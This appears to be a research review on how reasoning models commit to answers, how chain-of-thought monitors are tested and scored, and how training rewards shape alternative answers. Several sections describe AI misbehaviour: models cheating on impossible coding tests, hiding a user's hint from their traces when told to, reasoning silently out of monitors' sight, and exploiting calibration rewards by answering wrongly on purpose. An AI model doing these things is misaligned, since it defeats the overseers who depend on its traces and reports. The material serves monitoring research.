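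Other decisions may be settled before the trace begins, only at its end, or somewhere in between. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, before it had written any reasoning. Changing the activations flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often went on to justify the new decision. This is causal evidence that an early internal state can steer both the choice and the text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, a probe did little better than a text-only baseline for the first three quarters of the trace and became nearly perfect only at the end. The paper warns that by then a probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written.

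### Puzzles on which commitment builds up

Resampling suggests that models settle on an answer more gradually. *Many Solutions, One Answer* used it on puzzles in which five entities each take one of five values and either four or six complete assignments are valid. The solutions a model doesn't choose are also correct, unlike the kidney stone diagnosis, which is wrong if the patient has appendicitis. The puzzles still show when a model can no longer reach a different answer.

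For each of three models, the researchers took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles, cut its reasoning at every tenth of its length and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They measured the share of continuations that ended with the same solution as the original. The first two columns of figures show how far into the trace the median share first reached 90%. The last column shows how much the share rose around the first point where the model tried out a value, as in "Suppose E4 = V2".

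| Model | Four solutions | Six solutions | Rise at the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (32B) | 50% | 70% | 18 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% | 44 points |

So the models could still have reached other solutions during much of their reasoning. The first trial value considerably narrowed the possible outcomes, especially for Qwen3-1.7B, but usually didn't determine the answer alone. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers only 24 traces per model.

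The share had to approach 100% because the researchers chose which solution to count by looking at how each trace ended, so the rise is not itself a finding. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, the paper on harmful overthinking, proves that a perfect forecast of how a trace will end has no predictable drift. If a trace has a 0.3 chance of ending on the stone, and the next sentence will raise that to 0.6 half the time, it must lower it to zero the other half. Only the timing of the rise carries information about when the alternatives disappeared.

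### Task, model and measure

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the questions they used. A model can settle on an answer to a recall question before the trace begins, and Boppana and colleagues find the most performative text on these questions. Hard science questions and puzzles leave the model more to work out during the trace. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning and still found early boundaries in Gemma 4.

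The timing also varied by model. gpt-oss-20b reached the commitment boundary much later than Gemma 4, and on the puzzles with four or six solutions it took longer than either of the other two models.

The measures also differ. On a MATH-500 problem that a model nearly always solves, almost all continuations should agree from the start, as in the multiplication example. A jump halfway through the trace therefore shows when the model finished the calculation, but is little evidence of whether it was still considering a rival answer. On the puzzles, forcing answers early in the trace would have been of little use, because the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points when the researchers had four models answer without written reasoning.

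Averaging can also hide jumps. Suppose the probability of the eventual answer jumps from 0.3 to 1 in each of ten traces, but in a different tenth of each trace. The average then rises smoothly by 0.07 per tenth, even though no single trace does. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, made five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models answer at every tenth of the trace, and found that the average probability of the eventual answer rose along the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar rise in nearly all the models it tested and concludes that those models were really using their traces. Both averages are compatible with the single-sentence jumps that Scalena and colleagues found, but they count against the idea that models usually know the answer at the outset and write the whole trace for show.

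*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) resampled from points where success was uncertain, and about a third of them still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts. Continuing from those points could plausibly lead to either a right or a wrong answer.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

If a probe can detect when a model has settled on an answer, software can stop the trace there. The table shows results from two of the studies. "Accuracy kept" is accuracy after stopping early as a share of accuracy with the full trace.

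| Study and model | Questions | When the trace stops | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | Probe is 95% confident | 68% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | Probe is 80% confident | 50% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | Probe signals a final answer once | 39% | 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | Probe signals it five times in a row | 26% | 98% |

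(The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, without naming the thresholds.)

The method works best on tasks where reasoning improves answers least. On ZebraLogic, the probe that Scalena and colleagues trained on MATH-500 saved only 6% of tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. With a threshold, the model can also stop at a confident mistake that it would later have corrected. In the Python example, stopping at 90% would have returned the answer for the wrong version.

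Stable forced answers can signal when to stop reasoning without a probe, but relying on them can lower accuracy. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens. On two large sets of questions, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. Stopping there would have kept every answer and saved 56% to 65% of the tokens, but that point can be identified only in hindsight. A rule that stopped after three consecutive matching forced answers lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

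The difference arises because even a trace that wavers until the end has a last change of answer, and nobody can know at the time that a change is the last. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) could assign a commitment point to all 1,276 of the decisions it examined, in which agents chose among four directions. Only 753 of those decisions had text that stated the chosen action as a conclusion and then mentioned no other action.

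*VERS* (2026) tested more directly whether reasoning helps after an answer has apparently settled. It waited until four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens, and then either stopped the model or let it continue from the same text. Stopping lowered accuracy, so the model was correcting some wrong answers in its later reasoning.

Training may remove reasoning that comes after the answer is settled more safely than a stopping rule. Lorup fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. The trained model used about a third fewer tokens, with accuracy within one point of the original across 8,983 problems, and 86% of the reasoning it cut would have come after the answer was settled. But when both models could use up to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems.

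### Why a stable forced answer doesn't rule out a rival

A forced answer usually shows only which candidate the model finds most likely. If appendicitis leads the stone by 0.55 to 0.45 at every cut, the forced answer never changes, even though the stone is almost as likely. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss shifts in probability that don't change the leading answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forcing an immediate answer to forecasting questions gave the model's usual answer 67% of the time, but the probability was spread over several candidates. Reasoning mostly concentrated it on the most likely one.

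Forcing an answer with the words "Therefore, the final answer is" also pushes the model to choose when it might have kept deliberating. Ballon and colleagues gave models partial traces from other, usually weaker models whose forced answers were wrong at that point. On GPQA Diamond, with the first fifth of such a trace, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer at once and 43% to 68% if it could continue reasoning. With four fifths of the trace, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. The second model's greater ability explains part of the recovery, but not the difference between the two conditions, since both used the same model. A model forced to answer at once tends to repeat the error in the trace, even though it can sometimes correct that error by reasoning further.

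Even when every continuation agrees, the model may be able to produce a different answer if the facts change. *Many Solutions, One Answer* shows this with the added-facts test described earlier. On puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the last-place solution only 4% to 10% of the time when they could choose freely, but 95% to 100% of the time when the added facts pointed to it. Leaving an earlier answer in the conversation made OLMo 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to repeat it, but barely affected its ability to reach the other solutions when the facts required them.

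Success with the added facts shows that a model can settle on one answer without losing the ability to reach another. It doesn't prove that the model was weighing the other solutions all along, because added facts make a puzzle easier. A comparable test for the patient would be to wait until every continuation ends with appendicitis, add that there is blood in the urine, and see whether the diagnosis changes to a kidney stone.

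## Whether open alternatives make reasoning easier to monitor

A model that always ends its reasoning on appendicitis may still be able to diagnose a kidney stone, but an overseer usually sees only the text. Advocates of open traces argue that overseers learn more from a trace that names the rival hypotheses and explains the choice than from one that goes straight to an answer. The monitorability studies described below offer only indirect evidence on this question, because none of them varies the number of alternatives in a trace and measures how well a monitor does.

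### What the rejected options tell a monitor

Two traces about the patient both end with a diagnosis of appendicitis. The first bases it on the pain and fever. The second also covers the possibility of a stone, which would explain the pain but usually causes blood in the urine, and the test found none.

The second trace shows which diagnosis the model rejected and which finding led it to do so. A monitor can check that finding against the patient's record, and if the record does show blood in the urine, the error is obvious. The monitor can also predict that a different urine result might have changed the diagnosis. The first trace doesn't let the monitor do either, because everything in it could also be true of a patient with a stone.

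All this assumes that the stated reason is the real one. A monitor that took DeepSeek-R1's trace on the "New World Order" question at face value would have classified the model as undecided.

### What a longer list can hide

Critics reply that every extra option adds text and another place where the model can leave out what actually decided its answer. If the model states its real reason for each rejection with a probability of 0.9, independently, the chance that it states all of them is 0.9 with two candidates, where it rejects one, and 0.39 with ten, where it rejects nine. A monitor may only need the reason for rejecting the strongest rival, and then the other eight matter little. But if the patient's own guess tipped the model towards a stone, its omission is harder to notice in a trace with a careful paragraph on each of ten diseases than in a trace of two sentences.

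Keeping rival hypotheses outside a single trace creates a different problem. When the answer is chosen by a vote among traces, no single trace explains it. Five traces may all reach appendicitis for different reasons, and none of them includes the fact that three others reached a different answer. In tree search, the program can log every branch it dropped and the score it gave, but a reader can't tell from a score of 0.2 for the kidney stone what was wrong with that diagnosis.

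### OpenAI's three kinds of test

The most detailed tests of monitorability come from OpenAI. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The monitor is usually another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and the paper uses three kinds of test.

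In **intervention tests**, researchers change one thing in the input and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. One set uses real, de-identified medical cases. In one version, the researchers remove a section, such as the laboratory results, and then put it back. In another, they add the patient's own diagnosis, which is always correct.

**Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solution paths. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, using the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation with hyperbolic identities. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of these routes, so the monitor checks whether the trace shows one.

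**Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can confirm without reading the trace. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to find evidence of the decision to cheat.

The score for all three is based on

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Among cases with the property, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that the monitor flags. Among cases without it, the true negative rate (TNR) is the share that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another.

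Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell from a single run whether the intervention caused the answer. Suppose the model diagnoses a stone in 30% of runs without the patient's opinion and in 60% with it. The opinion then accounts for at least half of the stone diagnoses in runs that include it. A monitor that flags half of those diagnoses therefore scores 1 for sensitivity, and one that flags 40% scores 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Guan and colleagues multiply the sensitivity score by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs with the opinion and one for runs without. If both rates are 0.9, the monitor that flags 40% gets a final score of 0.72.

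The scoring can be lenient. In an example from the paper, a model follows a hint on a four-option question 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. The hint causes 94% of the answers that match it, but the monitor gets full credit for flagging only 71% of the matching answers, so it can miss about a quarter of those the hint caused.

### What the tests reward

These tests credit a trace for revealing the deciding factor, so rival answers count only if they help the monitor find it. In the test with the patient's opinion, a trace that discusses three diagnoses but omits the opinion fails, while a trace containing "the patient thinks it's a stone, and that fits" passes with only one candidate. The process tests reward alternatives even less, since a trace that shows one valid method does as well as one that compares all three. They also lack reliable negative cases, because a model can apply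 a valid method and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic slip. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1 and count only sensitivity.

The version that removes and restores a section of the case is the most relevant to the argument for open traces. If the missing section contains the urine test, the monitor has to detect whether that test changed the diagnosis, and a trace that includes the model's reasons for rejecting the stone would probably help. But the researchers didn't sort traces by how many diagnoses the model considered.

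Open traces could also lower the score on this metric. A coding agent that thinks through its options may mention altering the tests and then decide against it, and a crude monitor would flag the mention. In an invented example, a monitor reading brief traces catches 60% of cheating and clears 98% of honest runs, for a score of 0.59. If fuller traces let it catch 75% but clear only 75%, the score falls to 0.56. A capable monitor may avoid these false alarms. Guan and colleagues wrote examples in which a model mentions the intervention and gives the expected answer, but for another reason, and their monitor rarely flagged them.

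### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. Across several settings of reasoning effort, monitorability scores tended to rise with the length of the trace. Monitors that read only the trace also did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers.

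This counts against the worry that extra text mainly makes the deciding reason harder to find. It is weaker support for open alternatives, because longer traces also contain more of other things, such as calculations, checks and references to the prompt. To separate the effect of open alternatives from the effect of length, an experiment would have to compare traces of equal length with one, two and four candidates.

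Reading a long trace also takes more work, but that work seems to improve monitoring. When OpenAI increased monitors' reasoning effort, their scores rose faster if they could read the trace than if they saw only actions and answers.

OpenAI found two other ways to get more visible reasoning. One is to replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort, which can reach similar capability and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computation and any small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The other is to ask a follow-up question after the model has answered, such as whether it meaningfully used the hint. Follow-up questions helped most when the original reasoning was short, and the model's reasoning before it replied helped the monitor more than the reply itself.

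Someone could also ask a follow-up question, such as "Why not a kidney stone?" The original trace could then stay short, and the model would compare diagnoses only when someone needed it to. But OpenAI asked about hints and misconduct, not rejected answers, and a model asked afterwards may invent a reason for rejecting one.

### When RLVR helps a monitor

Even if RLVR narrows the answers a model considers, it apparently doesn't make the model harder to monitor, at least at first. OpenAI saw no material decline in monitorability over two of its large training runs, and scores rose in the early steps. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline with much more training.

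Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the early rise in two small models, Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained each on different kinds of problems for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They inserted hints into test questions and used the g-mean² score to measure how well a monitor could tell that a hint had influenced the answer. The table shows the average change for the two models on science, programming and general questions. The second column of figures gives the change from the best score in the first 300 steps.

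| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following problems ask the model to meet explicit constraints, such as a word limit. A second stage of training on them also made models already trained on the other types of problems easier to monitor, raising Qwen3-4B's best average score from 0.54 to 0.64. Science problems helped least. When trained only on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on programming.

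The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the best score in the first 300 steps, and a score that only fluctuated would also show a gain. The differences between kinds of training problem are more informative, since the same bias affects every row.

Difficulty also affected monitorability. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an average score of 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, compared with 0.21 after training on hard ones. Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions. This is a problem for advocates of open traces, because rival answers matter most on hard questions. Boppana and colleagues found that a trace tracks the model's answer more closely on hard questions. The two results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. A monitor may be able to see which answer a model is moving towards without seeing that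 a hint is the reason.

Versions of a model with less varied output, or lower entropy, were easier to monitor in most cases, which is the result most relevant to keeping alternatives open. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training may make models easier to monitor partly by narrowing them to fewer, more regular patterns of reasoning.

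That is some evidence against openness, but entropy doesn't measure how many rival hypotheses a trace considers. A model that always wrote the same comparison of three diagnoses would have low entropy. The correlation also comes from successive versions of models in training, so anything else that changed during training could explain it.

Xiong and colleagues also found that models that scored well attended more to the prompt and, when answering, less to the reasoning trace. The test checks for the influence of a hint in the prompt, so a model might score well by mentioning the hint often, even if its answer depends little on the trace.

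Allowing longer responses during training seems to have the opposite effect to the one OpenAI found. When the researchers raised the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the 1.5B model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI instead varied how long finished models reasoned, so a model can be easier to monitor when it reasons for longer, even though training it with a higher limit makes it harder to monitor at any given reasoning setting.

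### Several candidates in one activation

A model can also keep rival hypotheses open without writing them down. In an ordinary model, the next step receives the word the sampler drew but not the 0.3 probability the model gave the stone. Latent reasoning, also called continuous thought, removes this limit. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes how the software feeds the activations of the network's final layer back in as the next input, without choosing a token. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer in words.

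Those activations form a vector, a long list of numbers, and one vector can hold several candidates as a weighted sum. Let a, s and t be vectors that stand for appendicitis, the stone and the third cause. The model's state could then be

z = 0.5a + 0.3s + 0.2t

If the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a later layer can recover the weight on the stone hypothesis by multiplying z and s entry by entry and adding the products, which gives 0.3. When the urine test shows blood, the network could change the weights to the values calculated earlier, 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11, in a single step and without writing any text. Researchers call a combined state like z a superposition.

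The advantage is easiest to see in a search problem, such as finding out whether one town on a map can be reached from another. A written trace follows one road at a time and has to go back if that road leads nowhere. A superposed state can hold all the neighbouring towns at once, and each further step can add all of their neighbours. After five steps it covers every town within five roads of the start, much like a tree search that never has to prune.

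A continuous state can mathematically hold rival hypotheses, but this doesn't establish that a trained model uses it that way. In practice, the vectors for different ideas are rarely at exact right angles, so candidates interfere with one another, and the interference grows as more are added. Training may also give the model no reason to store more than one. If the model does store several, it keeps its options open as advocates want, but a monitor that reads text cannot detect any of them.

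### Tests of latent and looped models

Ferreira and colleagues compared latent and written reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. They asked each version questions with and without a correct hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A monitor had to tell, from the hinted run alone, whether the hint had changed the answer. Because the original models varied widely in how much they used hints, the researchers first trained them to rely on hints to differing degrees.

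They scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of hint use above a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Readable traces helped text monitors detect hint use on school mathematics problems but not on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In mathematics, the model's final answer contradicted the last step of its written working 79% of the time when it used the hint and 4% when it did not, and a text monitor could spot the mismatch. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the corresponding mismatch was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned, which appeared in 26% of traces with hint use and 7% of the others. Replacing the reasoning in cases of hint use with reasoning from unrelated questions forced a mismatch and raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

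Everyday questions allow several plausible lines of reasoning, so the model can write decent support for whichever answer the hint suggests. Similarly, if a patient's symptoms fit both appendicitis and a stone, a model that follows the patient's guess could give sound medical reasons for it.

Explaining why the other options are wrong might make this harder, and the dataset Ferreira and colleagues used could test that. Its human-written explanations include facts that support the right option and facts that refute the wrong ones. The researchers trained the written-reasoning model on the supporting facts only. A follow-up study could train a second version on both kinds and compare the monitor's success on the two models. If the traces were equally long, this would come close to the missing experiment on alternatives.

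Probes on the activations at the answer were usually the best monitors for both latent and written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. But the latent models' probes transferred poorly to a second set of everyday questions, scoring 0.74 for one latent model and 0.53 for the other, against 0.76 for the model with written reasoning. The study covers one small model with short traces, and it did not test whether any latent state held more than one candidate.

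Looped models can also reason without writing the steps down, by passing each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. This allows more computation per token without adding parameters. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested two looped models from ByteDance, called Ouro, at four, six and eight passes. Each question came with a deciding factor, such as the user's guess at the answer, and the score measured how often a monitor saw the model rely on that factor.

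More passes made little difference except on logic, science and engineering questions where the prompt told the model to leave the factor out of its trace. Going from four passes to eight cut the smaller Ouro model's score on these questions from 78% to 42% in logic, from 41% to 24% in science and from 54% to 44% in engineering. Neither shorter traces nor lower accuracy explained these drops. In the paper's examples, the model with four passes reasoned openly from the user's guess, while with eight it treated the guess as a check on its own work or didn't mention it.

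Looping alone doesn't seem to make a model hard to monitor. In the standard setting, with no instruction to hide anything, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81%, compared with 67% to 77% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models also differ in training and ability, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between different numbers of passes.

### How much models can now do without writing

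Leading models became able to do much more reasoning silently in 2026. The AI Security Institute measures this ability with mathematics problems that a model must answer without written working, and rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Earlier models had reached about 6 minutes.

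An earlier test by the institute had put Astra at about 30 minutes. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's system card for the model, notes the institute's warning that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. The system card reports that Astra's traces are less informative than those of earlier models. The commentary adds that Astra writes less by default, which leaves a monitor less to read. Astra became harder to monitor on some tests, including the medical cases.

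OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and says architectural changes did not cause it, although Astra uses some looping. According to the commentary, capability is probably not the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than the trend across earlier models would predict.

Later OpenAI research gives both explanations some support. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers work to lower it because better prediction usually makes a model more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that lowering perplexity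 reliably increases what models can do without a written trace, and that all leading developers should publish how the two are related in their own models.

Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to reason silently is only a proxy for monitorability, since a model that can work without a trace may still write an informative one. Even so, the institute sees the same trend across its tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

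For rival answers, this weakens Korbak and colleagues' 2025 assurance that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. It still does, but the chain now has to be much longer before the model needs to write it down. Comparing three diagnoses against a urine test takes a doctor much less than 40 minutes. The result may not carry over from mathematics to medicine, and the institute's test doesn't show whether Astra weighs several candidates or goes straight to a solution. But if such a model's trace mentions only appendicitis, that is poor evidence that the model never considered the stone. If the trace lists all three diagnoses, it may be a record of the comparison, or the model may have compared them silently and written the account afterward.

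Developers may be able to train models to produce traces that are easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this by rewarding models for reasoning that is informative about their output.

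## How training could reward keeping alternatives in view

Researchers who want models to keep rival answers in view have mostly tried changing the reward. They can score more of the final output, such as a confidence level or a list of answers, or they can score the trace. Scoring the trace is riskier because a model can learn to write whatever earns the score.

In the examples below, the patient has appendicitis with probability 0.5, a kidney stone with probability 0.3 and the third cause with probability 0.15. The remaining 0.05 covers conditions the model doesn't name.

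### From one answer to a scored list

Under ordinary RLVR, answering "appendicitis" earns an average reward of 0.5, and answering "kidney stone" earns 0.3. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training doesn't encourage the model to state that the patient may well have something else.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made confidence count. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward is

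R = c − (q − c)²

The variable c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability that it is correct. If the answer "appendicitis" is right half the time, a model that gives it with a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.75 when it is right and −0.25 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.25. With a confidence of 1, it gets 1 or −1, for an average of 0.

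Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximises this reward by giving the most probable answer and accurately stating the probability that it is right. If that probability is p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This is 0.25 for appendicitis and 0.09 for the stone, so rewarding accurate confidence doesn't favour the less probable answer.

Some similar rewards do favor deliberately wrong answers, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If the weight on the Brier score is doubled, answering "kidney stone" with an honest 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average, while an absurd answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the absurd answer beats any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being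 right, including appendicitis. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit such rewards on practical datasets by answering some questions wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing zero, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each one. The table also gives averages over six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
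|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the questions used in training but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse than in the untrained model, while RLCR roughly halved the error.

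This could encourage a model to consider rivals, since it is hard to know that confidence in appendicitis should be 0.5 without thinking about what else the patient might have. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration got worse when they cut the alternatives from a trace, which also suggests that considering rivals helps. But RLCR doesn't require the model to name any rival, so a trace that never mentions the stone can earn the full reward if the model ends with "appendicitis, 0.5".

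A pass@k reward encourages varied answers by crediting a group of k traces when at least one is right. With three traces, a model that always answers "appendicitis" earns 0.5 on average. A model that names each of the three conditions as often as it occurs, and gives a wrong answer the other 5% of the time, earns about 0.69. Three traces that each name a different condition would earn 0.95. However, each trace can still consider only one diagnosis, because the reward favours variety across the group rather than within a trace.

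Multi-Answer RL, which Puri and colleagues introduced in March 2026, asks for the whole list in one response. The model reasons once, then gives K different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score:

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) · Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

When only one answer can be right, the first sum is 1 if the list contains it and 0 otherwise, which is a pass@K reward for a single response. When K is also 1, the formula reduces to RLCR. A simpler version leaves out the confidences and counts only the correct answers. The table shows the expected reward for three ways of answering about the patient.

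| Response | Expected correct answers | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.196 | 0.754 |
| All three, with confidences of 1, 0 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.633 |
| An impossible disease (confidence 0) in place of the stone | 0.65 | 0.126 | 0.524 |

Putting all the confidence in appendicitis lowers the score by 0.12, and leaving out the stone lowers it by 0.23. The version that counts only correct answers would deduct 0.30 for leaving out the stone but nothing for the misplaced confidence.

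### What Multi-Answer RL achieved

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: listing plausible diagnoses, answering HotpotQA questions with one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing, and writing short programs. They compared a list of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The middle row for each task shows the single-answer model's results when prompted for three answers at once. All results in the table are from the versions trained without confidences.

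| Task | Training and prompt | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | One answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Missing information | One answer, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| Missing information | One answer, asked for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
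| Missing information | Three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programming | One answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Programming | One answer, asked for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

(The paper calls the first column of figures "coverage" and defines it as a share, but values above 1 make sense only as counts. For the separate samples, "first answer" means one of the three chosen at random.)

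In diagnosis, the model found more plausible conditions, but its first answer was right less often. The list format seems to be responsible for the loss, because asking the single-answer model for a list (middle row) lowered its first-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. Training on lists added correct answers without lowering that accuracy further.

The reward may also explain why training didn't restore the lost accuracy. It adds up the correct answers, so the total is the same whether the best diagnosis comes first or third. A developer who needs a single diagnosis could give extra credit for listing the best one first, though Puri and colleagues didn't test this.

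The savings in tokens depend on how many answers one wants. A list of three diagnoses took 677 tokens, 57% as many as three separate traces. One separate trace took about 400 tokens, and its answer was right more often.

### Why the tasks differ

In the diagnosis task, any condition on a reference list of plausible ones counts as correct, so more than one of the model's three answers can be right. A model trained to give one answer needs only one safe choice and tends to repeat it. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 answers per question from each model, the list-trained model gave about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model gave about four.

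Only the questions with missing information involve rival answers in the strict sense. More reasoning can't restore a missing paragraph, so the first guess stayed about as good as before, but the extra guesses were occasionally right. The improvement from 0.17 to 0.27 is probably overstated, because the table gives 0.17 for three samples and 0.19 for one of them, and three samples can't contain fewer correct answers on average than one of them does. Compared with the single-answer model when it is asked for a list, the gain is from 0.23 to 0.27.

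Programming tasks come with a full description and tests, so the model is uncertain only about whether its program works. All three programs can be correct, so they aren't rival answers. It is less clear why the first program improved so much. Part of the gain came from the prompt, which raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.35 before any training on lists. The scoring may also have helped. GRPO learns only from score differences between attempts at the same question, and these are more common when a response with three programs can score anything from 0 to 3.

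Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees differed, so programs that use the same method can count as different. In one of their examples, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in how they store intermediate values. The third uses a different method, dividing by ten repeatedly, though it counts zero as having no digits.

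Adding confidences to the reward improved calibration on all three tasks, but much less where information was missing. For the first diagnosis, calibration error fell from 0.16 when the model trained on lists without confidences to 0.01 when it trained with them. On the questions with missing information, it fell from 0.38 to 0.31, while RLCR with a single answer had an error of 0.13.

Puri and colleagues trace this to the model's tendency to make its confidences add up to one, even though fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. The reward penalises this tendency only weakly. If three answers have true probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, and the model gives them confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its reward is only about 0.06 lower than if it had given the true probabilities. The researchers expected that exploration during training could in principle overcome the tendency,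 but it didn't.

### Protecting rare answers across traces

Other methods leave each trace with one answer and try to keep the answers varied across traces. Puri and colleagues describe a group of methods that add an exploration bonus based on the final answer. Suppose that 12 of 16 traces answer "appendicitis", three answer "kidney stone" and one answers "malaria", and that each trace gets a bonus of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of traces that give that answer. The bonuses are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.5, so the least common diagnosis gets the largest bonus.

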